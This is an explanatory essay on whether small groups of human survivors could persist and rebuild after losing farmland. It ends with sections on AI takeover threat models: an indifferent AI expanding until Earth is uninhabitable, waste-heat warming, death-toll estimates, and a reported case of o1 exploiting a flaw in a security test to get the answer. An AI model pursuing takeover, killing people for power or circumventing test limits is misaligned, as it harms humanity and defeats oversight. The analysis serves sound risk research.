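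Richards assumes that every crop in the United States dies at once and that none can ever grow outdoors again. People, factories and power stations are unharmed, but there is no foreign trade. With careful rationing, the country's food would last 21 or 22 months if the crops died just before the autumn harvest, the worst time of year, and almost 70 months if they died in December.

During that time, Americans would have to build factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas. Companies already make animal feed this way. Feeding the whole country would take about 16% of its annual gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. The bacteria don't provide a complete diet, so people would need other foods or supplements. Richards thinks that the country could probably finish in time, with little room for error, and that its gas reserves could then feed the present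 population for over five centuries.

This is good evidence that people don't strictly need farmland to live. It is much weaker evidence that they would survive losing it to a more powerful actor, because Richards's plan works only if people control gas fields, power stations and heavy industry, and an actor that wanted the farmland for energy would probably want the gas too. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people lose industry but keep their farms, and Richards assumes the reverse, so neither model covers people who have lost both.

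The models also calculate the size of the loss from physics or set it in advance. How far a nuclear winter reduces the harvest depends on soot, sunlight and temperature, which don't respond to what the survivors do, whereas a stronger actor that wants land could. Farmers who plough new fields in the tropics after a nuclear winter can expect to keep the crop, but if machines are spreading across the same region, they might take the new fields next.

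A gradual loss would at least give people more warning than Richards allows. If farmland disappeared over 20 years instead of overnight, people would have time to build the factories while most of them were still well fed. But they would have to compete with the economy that was displacing them to buy the steel, gas and electricity, and their incomes might already be falling.

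## How few people could recover, and how far

If a loss of food left a few thousand people alive and then ended, they could recover in three ways. Their numbers could grow, their descendants could stay genetically healthy, and they could rebuild technology and the institutions that keep it running, such as schools, courts and markets. One kind of recovery can happen without the others. The people of Pingelap, an atoll in the Pacific, regained their numbers after a disaster that left about 20 of them alive, but many of their descendants have an inherited eye disorder. For most of human history, people maintained their numbers and health without industry.

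### Chance births and deaths

A small group can die out through bad luck even when conditions are good. If a generation has only four children, the chance that they are all the same sex is 1 in 8. With 20 children, the chance is about 1 in 500,000.

The number of daughters each woman raises is also partly luck. Suppose women raise 1.1 daughters on average, but the number varies at random, so that a third of women raise none. One woman's line of daughters then has about an 82% chance of ending sooner or later. For *n* women whose luck is independent,

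chance that every line ends = 0.824^*n*.

The risk that every woman's line dies out is 14% for ten women and about 1 in 16,000 for 50. If the average rises to 1.5 daughters per woman, the risk for ten women falls to about 1 in 6,000. If the average is below one, every line eventually ends, though a larger starting group takes longer to disappear.

Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, ran into this problem when they simulated a 6,300-year voyage to a planet around the nearest star, with each year's births and deaths determined partly by chance. At first, women in the simulation had two children each on average, which is slightly too few to replace both parents because some people are infertile and some die young. A crew of 150 died out after about 600 years, and even a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years.

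Marin and Beluffi then let women have three children on average whenever the ship had room. A crew of 150 now completed the voyage, even though a disaster killed 30% of them in the year 2,500. The voyage failed only when the rules limited childbearing to a few years of a woman's life, such as ages 35 to 40. In these simulations, the birth rate mattered far more than the number of people at the start.

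Luck in individual births and deaths mostly threatens groups of fewer than about 50, because it averages out in larger ones. Droughts and epidemics strike everyone in one place together, so even a group of several thousand in a single valley is exposed to them.

### Inbreeding and effective population size

Most people carry a few faulty gene variants that cause harm only when a person inherits two copies, one from each parent. Related parents are more likely to both pass on the same variant. Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient, *F*, which is the chance that a child's two copies of a gene both come from the same copy in a shared ancestor. It is 25% for the child of a brother and sister, 6.25% for the child of first cousins and about 1.6% for the child of second cousins. Marin and Beluffi use 5% as the level at which harmful effects begin.

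In a small, closed group, everyone eventually becomes related. How fast this happens depends on the effective population size, *N_e*. This is the size of an idealised group, with random mating and equal chances of becoming a parent, that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. *N_e* is usually smaller than the census population, or head count, partly because the head count includes children and old people, who are not having children. An uneven number of mothers and fathers also lowers *N_e*. If 10 men fathered all the children of 90 women, the group would lose variety as quickly as an idealised group of 36.

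After *t* generations, the average inbreeding coefficient is roughly

*F* = 1 − (1 − 1/(2*N_e*))^*t*.

If *N_e* stays at 50 for ten generations, or about 250 years, *F* reaches nearly 10%, which is higher than for the children of first cousins. If *N_e* stays at 500, *F* reaches only 1%. A single generation at 20 adds just 2.5%. A group that shrinks to 20 people and then grows quickly may therefore keep more of its genetic variety than one that stays at 50 for centuries.

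*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a simulation study of why the Neanderthals died out, tested how much inbreeding populations of different sizes could survive. When inbreeding was as harmful as researchers have measured it to be in modern humans, it put only the smallest starting population, of 50, at risk. Groups of 100 or more survived in virtually every scenario. But the researchers ran each scenario only ten times, and a population with a 5% risk of extinction would survive all ten runs about 60% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence against a large risk from inbreeding in groups of 100, but only weak evidence against a small one.

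### Pingelap

About 1,000 people lived on Pingelap when a typhoon struck in the 1770s, according to *Health and Diet among People Living in an Isolated Area* (Sakai, Nakazawa and Abraham, 2020). The storm killed about 90% of them. Food then ran short, and hunger killed most of the survivors, leaving only about 30 people two weeks later. Other accounts give 20 survivors, and *Molecular Mechanisms Governing Sight Loss in Inherited Cone Disorders* dates the typhoon to 1755.

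The atoll's population recovered from 20 people in 1775 to roughly 1,000 by the eve of the Second World War, growing by an average of about 2.4% a year. That count excludes some 300 islanders whom the German colonial administration had moved to a larger island after another typhoon in 1905.

One of the men who survived the typhoon on Pingelap carried a single faulty copy of a gene that the colour-sensing cells of the eye need. It did him no harm, and the disorder first appeared in the fourth generation, when some children inherited two copies. These children saw no colour and had poor sight in bright light. Today the disorder affects nearly 10% of Pingelapese people, compared with about 1 in 30,000 people elsewhere, and another 30% carry one copy. If there were 20 survivors, the faulty version has risen from 1 in 40 copies of the gene after the typhoon to about 1 in 4 now.

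Pingelap therefore shows that a few dozen people can be enough to restore a population, at a lasting cost to health. Ashkenazi Jews are a much larger example. Rodriguez cites a genetic estimate that 10 million of them descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, including Tay-Sachs, but their numbers still grew rapidly. (Those 350 people lived among much larger populations with which they could trade, so they were not a refuge in the way an atoll is.)

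Like the Brazilian censuses, both examples leave out the groups that died out.

### How many people are enough

Most estimates of the minimum viable population for humans come from research on space travel, because a starship or a Mars base cannot count on newcomers. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulation of a small Mars settlement. *HERITAGE* (2017) reports the anthropologist John Moore's estimate for a starship, and *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) gives a much higher one. Salotti (2020) asked how many workers a colony would need in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*. Rodriguez's range is for repopulating the Earth.

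| Source | People needed | Period | What the group must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* | 22 | 28 years | Keep at least 10 members |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | Survive every simulated voyage |
| Salotti | 110 | None set | Do all the work that life on Mars requires |
| *HERITAGE* (Moore's estimate) | 150–180 | 200 years | Complete the voyage |
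| Rodriguez | 100–1,000 | None set | Keep enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth |
| *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* | 14,000–44,000 | About 150 years | Stay in good health despite a severe catastrophe |

The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest, mainly because the estimates answer different questions. Twenty-eight years is about one generation, too short for inbreeding to matter. The 2014 starship paper uses a much stricter standard, which requires good health over five generations and allows for at least one severe catastrophe in that time. It recommends 40,000 people, including 23,400 of reproductive age, and rejects earlier proposals of a few hundred as far too low.

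The figure of 98 depends on strict rules. Marin and Beluffi's crew members start out young and unrelated, and the ship's managers adjust the allowed number of births every year. Rules can also be too strict. When the simulation banned all inbreeding, a crew of 25 couples died out about half the time because people ran out of permitted partners.

Survivors of a collapse would have no such managers, and many of them might be too old to have children or already related. But they could leave to look for other groups, which a starship crew cannot do. Even one or two newcomers in each generation would slow inbreeding considerably.

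The lower figures seem more relevant to avoiding extinction. The Brazilian societies that recovered from about 100 people had no breeding plan, though nobody knows how many others failed. A few hundred people of mixed ages would probably survive if they had enough food and no major disaster. Several thousand would be much safer and have less inherited disease. Rodriguez points out that falling below the minimum raises the risk of extinction but does not make it certain.

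She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. That range is far higher than most of these figures but compatible with them, because survivors scattered over the world might live in hundreds of groups, each too small to last by itself.

### A disputed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Hu and colleagues analysed the DNA of 3,154 living people and inferred that the ancestors of everyone alive today included only about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The total population, including children and older people, would probably have been a few thousand.

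Their method, FitCoal, uses the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many genetic variants occur in just one of the sampled genomes, how many occur in two, and so on. Past changes in population size alter the tally, so researchers can look for the history that best reproduces it. But very different histories can produce nearly the same tally.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested whether this had misled Hu and colleagues. They constructed a history with a mild decline, chosen so that its tally almost matched that of the severe bottleneck. They then simulated DNA from it and ran three methods on the result. Two recovered roughly the right history, but the third, FitCoal, inferred a sharp bottleneck that had never happened.

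Deng and colleagues also found it odd that Hu and colleagues had detected the bottleneck in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of African and non-African populations had not yet separated 900,000 years ago, so a real bottleneck should have affected them all. *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, February 2025) reported that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

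The original team replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They compared FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to build the mild history, and found that FitCoal calculated the expected tallies much more accurately. When they simulated a population that had gone through the bottleneck, FitCoal detected it but mushi did not. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the team also found no significant difference between the bottlenecks it inferred for African and non-African populations.

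This answers the objection about African populations better than it answers the main criticism. The worry was that FitCoal finds bottlenecks that never happened, and a method that detects every real bottleneck may still do that. Mushi's failure to detect the bottleneck is also unsurprising if it ran with settings like those Deng and colleagues chose, because those settings ruled out sudden population crashes.

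*A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) gives another account of human ancestry, in which the ancestral population split in two about 1.5 million years ago and the two parts merged again about 300,000 years ago. It also infers a strong bottleneck in the population that supplied about 80% of the ancestry of people alive today, but places it just after the split, several hundred thousand years before Hu and colleagues' date. The fossil evidence is also inconclusive. Chris Stringer says in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that a severe worldwide change in climate should have left more of a gap in the fossil record everywhere.

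The bottleneck of 900,000 years ago is too uncertain to support an argument about modern survivors. Even if it was real, its survivors already knew how to live off the land, and no other species was taking that land for its own use.

### How long regrowth takes

If a population of *N* grows at a steady yearly rate *r*, the time it needs to reach a size *P* is

years = ln(*P*/*N*) / ln(1 + *r*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the time to return to 8.3 billion people, assuming that land and food are free to use.

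| Survivors | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18,200 years | 1,830 years | 620 years |
| 10,000 | 13,600 years | 1,370 years | 460 years |
| 1 million | 9,000 years | 910 years | 310 years |

The growth rate affects recovery time much more than the number of survivors does. Starting with 100 people instead of 10,000 adds about 460 years at 1% growth, while slowing growth from 1% to 0.1% adds more than 12,000 years.

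Growth of 3% a year is biologically possible, since many of the surviving Brazilian societies managed it for decades, but sustaining it for 460 years would be much harder. Between the beginnings of farming and the industrial revolution, the world's population grew by well under 0.1% a year on average, because disease, war and land shortages repeatedly cancelled out growth. Survivors in an empty world would have plenty of land, at least at first. If they remembered that germs cause disease and kept their water clean, more of their children would survive than in most past societies.

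Repeated disasters would slow recovery or prevent it. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year but a disaster halves it once a century. It still grows by about 35% a century, and 10,000 people need about 4,500 years to reach 8.3 billion. If it grows by only 0.5% a year between the same disasters, it shrinks by about 18% a century and eventually dies out.

Technology could recover before the population returned to its former size. At 1% annual growth, 10,000 people would become 10 million in about 700 years, and England had fewer than 10 million people when it began to industrialise.

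### Why survivors might rebuild farming and industry

In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would leave people without advanced technology indefinitely. To be cautious, she assumed that survivors had lost both farming and industry and would have to start again as hunter-gatherers.

She is most confident about farming. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, all fairly soon after the last ice age gave way to a warmer and steadier climate about 11,700 years ago. This suggests that farming is not especially hard to invent once the climate allows it. Survivors would also have a great advantage over the first farmers, who spent many generations turning wild grasses into wheat and maize, because domesticated crops already exist in fields and seed banks.

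Rodriguez draws on *The Knowledge*, a book by the researcher Lewis Dartnell about restarting civilisation after a pandemic. Survivors could fertilise their fields with nitrogen from manure, potassium from wood ash and phosphorus from crushed bones. They could make hoes and scythes and take ploughs from museums. With these methods and good crop rotation, one farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them to become smiths, teachers or doctors.

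Industry is less certain to return, because the industrial revolution happened only once. But it may have spread too fast for other peoples to invent industry independently. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so distant peoples had time to invent it themselves, whereas steam engines and factories reached other countries within decades. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a commentary on a talk by Jebari, also makes this argument, but calls it very speculative and says it does not show that industry would return.

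Other societies may also have come close to industrialising. The economic historian Eric Jones argues that China was beginning to do so under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), when it had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machines. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Historians disagree about whether China was unlucky or lacked something that Britain later had, such as cheap coal combined with high wages, which made it worth inventing machines to replace workers.

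To quantify this uncertainty, Rodriguez assumed that industry has the same chance of appearing in every year after farming begins. The chance that it appears within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average wait. Her best guess for *T* is 10,000 years, which gives a 90% range of about 500 to 30,000 years for the actual wait. In a pessimistic version, where the British industrial revolution was a lucky accident, the average wait is 90,000 years.

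These figures are for people starting from nothing, but survivors would have engines to take apart, books to read and some memory of what is possible. Rodriguez therefore thinks recovery would be 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. Her best guess is that it would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

### Why they might not

Much of the knowledge needed to run a modern economy is held by the people who do the work. Rodriguez expects recovery to become much harder if it takes longer than a human lifetime, because by then everyone who had worked in the old power stations and factories would be dead. A manual on making steel is a poor substitute for someone who has made it. Even basic survival can depend on such skills. Rodriguez gives the example of the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 men died slowly in the Arctic because they could not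 hunt as the local Inuit did.

A small group also has too few people to practise every trade. Salotti modelled this for Mars by comparing the hours of work that survival requires with the hours people have. If one settler alone would need *r* hours a year for some task, each of *n* settlers needs only *r*/*n*^α hours, because they can share buildings and tools and specialise. The exponent α depends on the task. If α is one half, for example, each of 100 settlers does a tenth of the work a lone settler would.

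Salotti's estimate of 110 settlers is very uncertain, and it assumes a well-organised group with modern tools. Survivors on Earth would not have to make their own air, so they could live with far fewer trades. But returning to industry would require miners, chemists, machinists and many others at the same time. If vehicles and computers last only about ten years, as Salotti assumes, a small group would have little time to learn how to replace them.

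Past generations have already mined much of the coal and metal ore that was easiest to reach, and Rodriguez expects this to slow recovery. The problem is worse for fuels than for metals, because survivors can't reuse burned coal but could melt down scrap metal, such as the iron in bridges, with less energy than smelting ore takes. They might use charcoal and water power instead of coal, although charcoal requires a great deal of forest.

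*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates how resource depletion could lead to repeated collapses. In one scenario, civilisation uses up its resources, collapses and starts again with only part of the original supply. When it recovered 15% or less of that supply, it went through three rapid cycles of collapse and recovery in 1,000 years. With faster depletion as well, it went through up to eight. When depletion was slow and the recovered share was high, it did not collapse. The modellers chose these rates, so the results are not a forecast, but they suggest that a first recovery might not last.

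Rodriguez estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would regain a technological civilisation, which looks high in comparison. She assumes that only a natural disaster that kills everyone could stop recovery, and puts the yearly chance of one at 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. If recovery takes *T* years, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−*T*/870,000), or about 96% for 33,000 years.

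That yearly risk is probably too low for a small remnant, since our ancestors were spread over large areas for much of that time. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, people would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 4% chance of lasting 33,000. The chance of recovery is therefore high only if it happens fairly quickly. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people survive for hundreds of thousands of years but never industrialise again.

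Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after writing it and warned that parts were probably substantially wrong. She had also come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, mostly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

Institutions are even harder to assess. Rodriguez expects surviving values and customs to help, but she found this difficult to reason about and considers it speculative. For Sienicki and Sienicki, recovery means that people keep or regain the capacities that a workable human future requires. This could happen even after centuries at a much lower level, and it need not involve recreating today's governments and technologies.

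The case that survivors could rebuild farming is strong if the climate stays suitable, but the case for rebuilding industry is weaker because it rests on one example and on guesses about how much knowledge would survive. Still, nothing in it suggests that a second industrial revolution would be impossible.

### Recovery requires the cause to have ended

All of these arguments assume that the cause of the collapse has stopped. The typhoon passed, and Pingelap's islanders could fish and plant again. Dartnell's pandemic is over by the time his survivors start to rebuild.

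If the cause of the deaths continues, it can limit or prevent recovery. Suppose the land left to 10,000 survivors can feed 50,000 people. At 3% growth a year, the population reaches that limit in about 54 years and then stops growing. If the land keeps shrinking, the population has to shrink with it. If women continue to raise fewer than one daughter each on average, the population will eventually die out, whatever its starting size.

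Technological recovery depends on the same condition, since survivors can rebuild industry only if they are free to use the mines, forests and rivers it needs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a society that recovered from collapse could be permanently disempowered, for example if the AI systems that had displaced it remained in control.

Pingelap atoll has only 1.8 square kilometres of land, and by the 1950s it was so overcrowded that many people left for Mand, a community on the much larger island of Pohnpei. In 2010, Mand had 459 inhabitants and Pingelap had 258. If a stronger actor had confined survivors to the last patches of farmland, they would have no larger place to move to.

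## How far an indifferent AI would take the resources people live on

Whether survivors of an AI takeover could keep even a small atoll depends on how much of the planet the AI would use and whether it had any reason to spare some of it. Some researchers think an indifferent AI, one that doesn't care whether people live or die, would keep expanding until nobody could live on Earth. Others think few powerful AIs would be completely indifferent, and that even slight concern would be enough because keeping people alive would take so few resources. Machines might also displace people through ordinary markets and stop at land that isn't worth buying.

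### Why expansion might not stop

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that an indifferent AI would keep expanding as long as it gained more by taking something than it used up in taking it. He is responding to a common objection that an AI could leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids, since the solar system is full of energy and raw materials. Soares replies that the AI could use both.

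Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the plants and animals on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. On that figure, burning all living things would give an AI only as much energy as it could collect from ten days of sunlight. The Sun offers far more, and an AI that surrounded it with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would freeze the Earth by blocking its sunlight, even if it never touched the planet.

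In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates how much an AI would lose by sparing that sunlight. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its collectors for Earth would lose that share of the sunlight it could collect. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect $77 from him, because he would have to want to give it.

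Yudkowsky's simplest explanation of why an AI would want all the sunlight is commercial. A company that built an AI content with one solar panel in the woods would call it a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with many goals would want all the sunlight if more energy always served at least one of them, and that even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy.

He cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1 as evidence that companies are already training AI systems to be persistent. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's software, started the program itself and retrieved the answer. This is good evidence of persistence within a task. It is much weaker evidence about how much energy an AI would take, because a persistent system can still have a goal that it can finish. The commercial argument is stronger because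 it requires only that some AI keeps expanding, not that they all do.

Expansion could also be fast. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In the Forethought interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, he argues that a shortage of raw materials would not be a hard barrier. He also argues that competition makes restraint unstable, presumably because anyone who grew slowly would soon be much weaker than those who did not.

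*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* explains why this growth would be worse for remote communities than a war or a plague. A bomb only destroys what is within its blast radius, and people can become immune to a disease, but an industrial civilisation stops growing only when it runs out of matter and energy. By then it might have covered the Earth with machinery, heated it or taken it apart. The page allows for exceptions, including an AI that people stop partway and one that cares a little about them.

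### The heat that machines would give off

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, so enough growth would warm the planet even without greenhouse gases. A planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. On average, each square metre of the Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight. In the simple model that Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use, if machines add *Q* watts per square metre, then

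new temperature = old temperature × (1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4),

with temperatures in kelvins, which count from absolute zero.

Suppose *Q* is 100 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is 51,000 terawatts (trillion watts). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts. Machines would therefore have to use about 2,700 times as much energy as the world uses now.

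That takes between 11 and 12 doublings. At 2% growth a year, roughly the average of the industrial era, it would take about 400 years. If energy use doubled every year, as Binder expects output to do, it would take less than 12 years.

Seen from space, the Earth radiates as if its temperature were about −19 °C, because much of the radiation comes from the cold upper atmosphere. An extra 100 watts per square metre would raise that temperature by about 23 °C. The same formula gives 26 °C of warming at the surface, which would raise its average from about 15 °C to 41 °C.

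The table applies the formula to three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam take from other research, and to the 100-watt example.

| Surface warming | Extra heat per square metre | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 20 watts | 550 times | 9.1 | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 12 °C | 42 watts | 1,100 times | 10.1 | Large areas too hot for people and similar mammals |
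| 26 °C | 100 watts | 2,700 times | 11.4 | Average temperature of 41 °C |
| 42 °C | 172 watts | 4,600 times | 12.2 | The planet may start to lose its water |

Energy use would have to double only about three times to raise warming from 6 °C to 42 °C. If it doubled every year, people would have about three years between the first signs of ecological collapse and the point where the planet was losing its water. The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula holds the atmosphere constant, while in reality warmer air contains more water vapour, which traps more heat.

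#### Why refuges would fail together

Air cools by about 6.5 °C for every kilometre of altitude, so villagers would have to move about 4 kilometres higher to escape 26 °C of warming. Few places are that high, and hardly anything grows there. Parts of the polar regions might still be cool enough to live in at first.

Two more doublings, to 400 watts per square metre, would end that too. The formula then gives an average surface temperature of about 95 °C. Heat on this scale would affect every refuge, and all of them would fail within a few years of each other. A shelter with its own power could last longer, but it would have to keep pumping heat out into even hotter air.

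An AI that needed cool surroundings might stop earlier. This probably wouldn't protect people much, because machines can work at temperatures that kill people. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information rises in proportion to temperature, so 26 °C of warming would increase it by only 9%. An AI that valued the cold might instead make the planet far too cold for people.

An AI could release its waste heat in space instead of on Earth. In a speculative essay, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect heat to become the main limit on AI growth in the coming decades and suggest moving data centres into orbit. Machines in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, so a large orbital data centre would need cooling fins covering several square kilometres. It would also have to run long enough to make up for the heat of its own launch. If an AI found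 space more convenient, the Earth might stay habitable for a long time even if no one had decided to spare it, at least until solar collectors in space began to block the Sun.

The amount of heating also depends on where the energy comes from. Solar panels on the ground mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and they add heat only because they reflect less of it than the surface they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's model, covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would add about 102 watts per square metre. The real figure would be lower, because clouds do much of the reflecting and panels would not darken them. Heating the Earth much more than this would require nuclear fusion or sunlight collected in space and sent down. If an AI relied on solar panels on the ground, people would therefore run out of food well before the heat killed them.

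### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he disagreed with Soares about the reasons.

Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people, mostly because it would save time. An AI that didn't care about keeping the Earth livable could build its industry faster, and he thinks that taking care would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A delay would leave the AI with fewer resources because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach.

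A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as the feelings of fictional characters or respect for gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks an AI might easily have an equally faint preference about the civilisation that built it, and he does not see how anyone could be confident that it wouldn't.

The two sides largely agree on how small a share of its resources an AI would give up by sparing people. Yudkowsky estimates that Earth's sunlight is about half a billionth of the Sun's output, which is within Christiano's range or close to it. They disagree about whether an AI would want to give up even that much. Yudkowsky points out that even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until his money ran out, he would probably never fund any particular one, because there are far more possible causes than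 he could fund.

That would be a good reply if an AI's preferences were random, but they come from training, mostly on material by and about people. The harder problem is what those preferences would turn into. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. He expects such an AI to satisfy that preference by building an improved imitation, much as people who protected a wilderness might redesign it to reduce the suffering of wild animals. He thinks getting an AI to care about actual people, even slightly, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in general.

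Soares later stressed in the same thread that his post was only about completely indifferent AIs. He and Christiano largely agree on that question. Christiano accepts that total indifference could kill everyone, but he thinks other causes of death are more likely. AIs at war with each other might need to seize resources quickly, a weak AI might kill people because it couldn't control them any other way, and some AIs might have specific plans for the Earth.

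### Greenblatt's estimate

In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
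| Killing that helps an AI take or keep power | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead | 8% | 4% |

The figures for killing during a takeover apply only if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The number killed could range from almost nobody to most of the population. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people because they would find it harder to win without killing, and failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill many more.

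Greenblatt explains the estimate for industrial expansion in the most detail. He starts from the view that an AI with full power and no reason to keep people alive would eventually kill everyone. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough. That leaves roughly a 70% chance (85% × 80%) that people are protected.

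Two possibilities make survival a little more likely. An AI might care about people much more than slightly, which Greenblatt considers perhaps 30% likely, or it might not want to expand quickly. Accounting for these, he estimates about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. On average, he expects expansion to kill about 30% of people.

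To combine all the causes, he assumes a 25% chance that everyone dies and a death toll of about 35% of people otherwise. The expected share of people who die is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth as it is would use the most resources, though probably less than a billionth of what the AI could eventually reach. Moving people into shelters while machines wrecked the planet outside would use less. Storing and running digital copies of their minds might use about a trillionth.

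Greenblatt does not count it as death if a person becomes a digital copy and accepts this on reflection, so his survivors could include people with no living body. The number of biological humans left could therefore be smaller than his estimate suggests.

#### Why an AI might protect people

An AI might spare people because it cares about them a little, or because someone else might reward it for doing so. Greenblatt mentions rewards from aliens that the AI might meet one day, and from deals with distant civilisations that it could never contact but whose choices it could predict. The AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone who will reward it for sparing people.

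Soares accepts that an AI might sell records of human brains to aliens, but he doubts that most people would call this surviving. He also says arguments for cooperating with unreachable civilisations have looked like nonsense to him whenever he has examined them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would have any reason to keep people alive at no more than 10% to 15%.

The result depends heavily on the chance of a slight reason. If that chance is 15% instead of 85%, the first multiplication gives a 12% chance that people are protected, not 70%. Neither figure is based on observation, since no AI has ever been in this position. Greenblatt's 25% is best read as one informed person's guess. He had implied about 33% in an earlier comment under Soares's post, and later added that he now thought extinction notably less likely than that.

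#### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt gives three reasons why slight concern might fail to protect people:

- The AI is so impatient that losing a month matters a great deal to it.
- Several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down.
- The AI never gets round to it, much as large organisations neglect cheap tasks that have little to do with their work.

Pausing to protect people would matter much more to an AI that was racing a rival. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every year, and one stops expanding for a month to move people into shelters. Its industry would end up about 6% smaller than its rival's. That would barely reduce the two AIs' combined resources, but it could decide a war between them. If their industry doubled every month, the AI that stopped would end up with half as much as its rival.

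"Slight concern" can also mean different things. One AI might set aside a billionth of whatever it had for people, which would be plenty. Another might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to human survival. If sparing the Earth meant losing even a billionth of all reachable galaxies, that may still be several galaxies, so this second AI would not do it, even though it would truthfully say it prefers that humans survive. Greenblatt's argument works only for an AI of the first kind.

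### Land that machines might not want

People could lose their land without a takeover if machines outbid them for it. Some land might remain as a refuge, because a buyer stops when the next field isn't worth its price.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula to show how incomes might change:

output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*.

*L* is labour, including AI workers, *K* is capital such as machines and factories, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one extra worker would add to output, and a field rents for what one extra field would add. The number of AI workers and factories can grow while the amount of land stays fixed.

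Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. Wages halve, while the rent of a field rises about 500 times. Someone whose wage could once rent 100 fields can now rent a tenth of one. Better technology in general would not let them rent more, because in the formula it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. Higher crop yields would help, but farmers would still have to match what machines would pay for the land.

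Other economic models suggest very low wages too. Yale economist Restrepo (2025) finds that wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and that workers' share of income approaches zero. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that people could be priced out of the machines they work with and left with only what they can earn without them.

Trade would not necessarily stop an AI from taking these resources. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. But Barnett and Yudkowsky both stress that the weaker party's gain need not be enough to live on. The stronger party may also gain more by taking the weaker party's land than by trading for its work, as Yudkowsky says of Europeans in the Americas.

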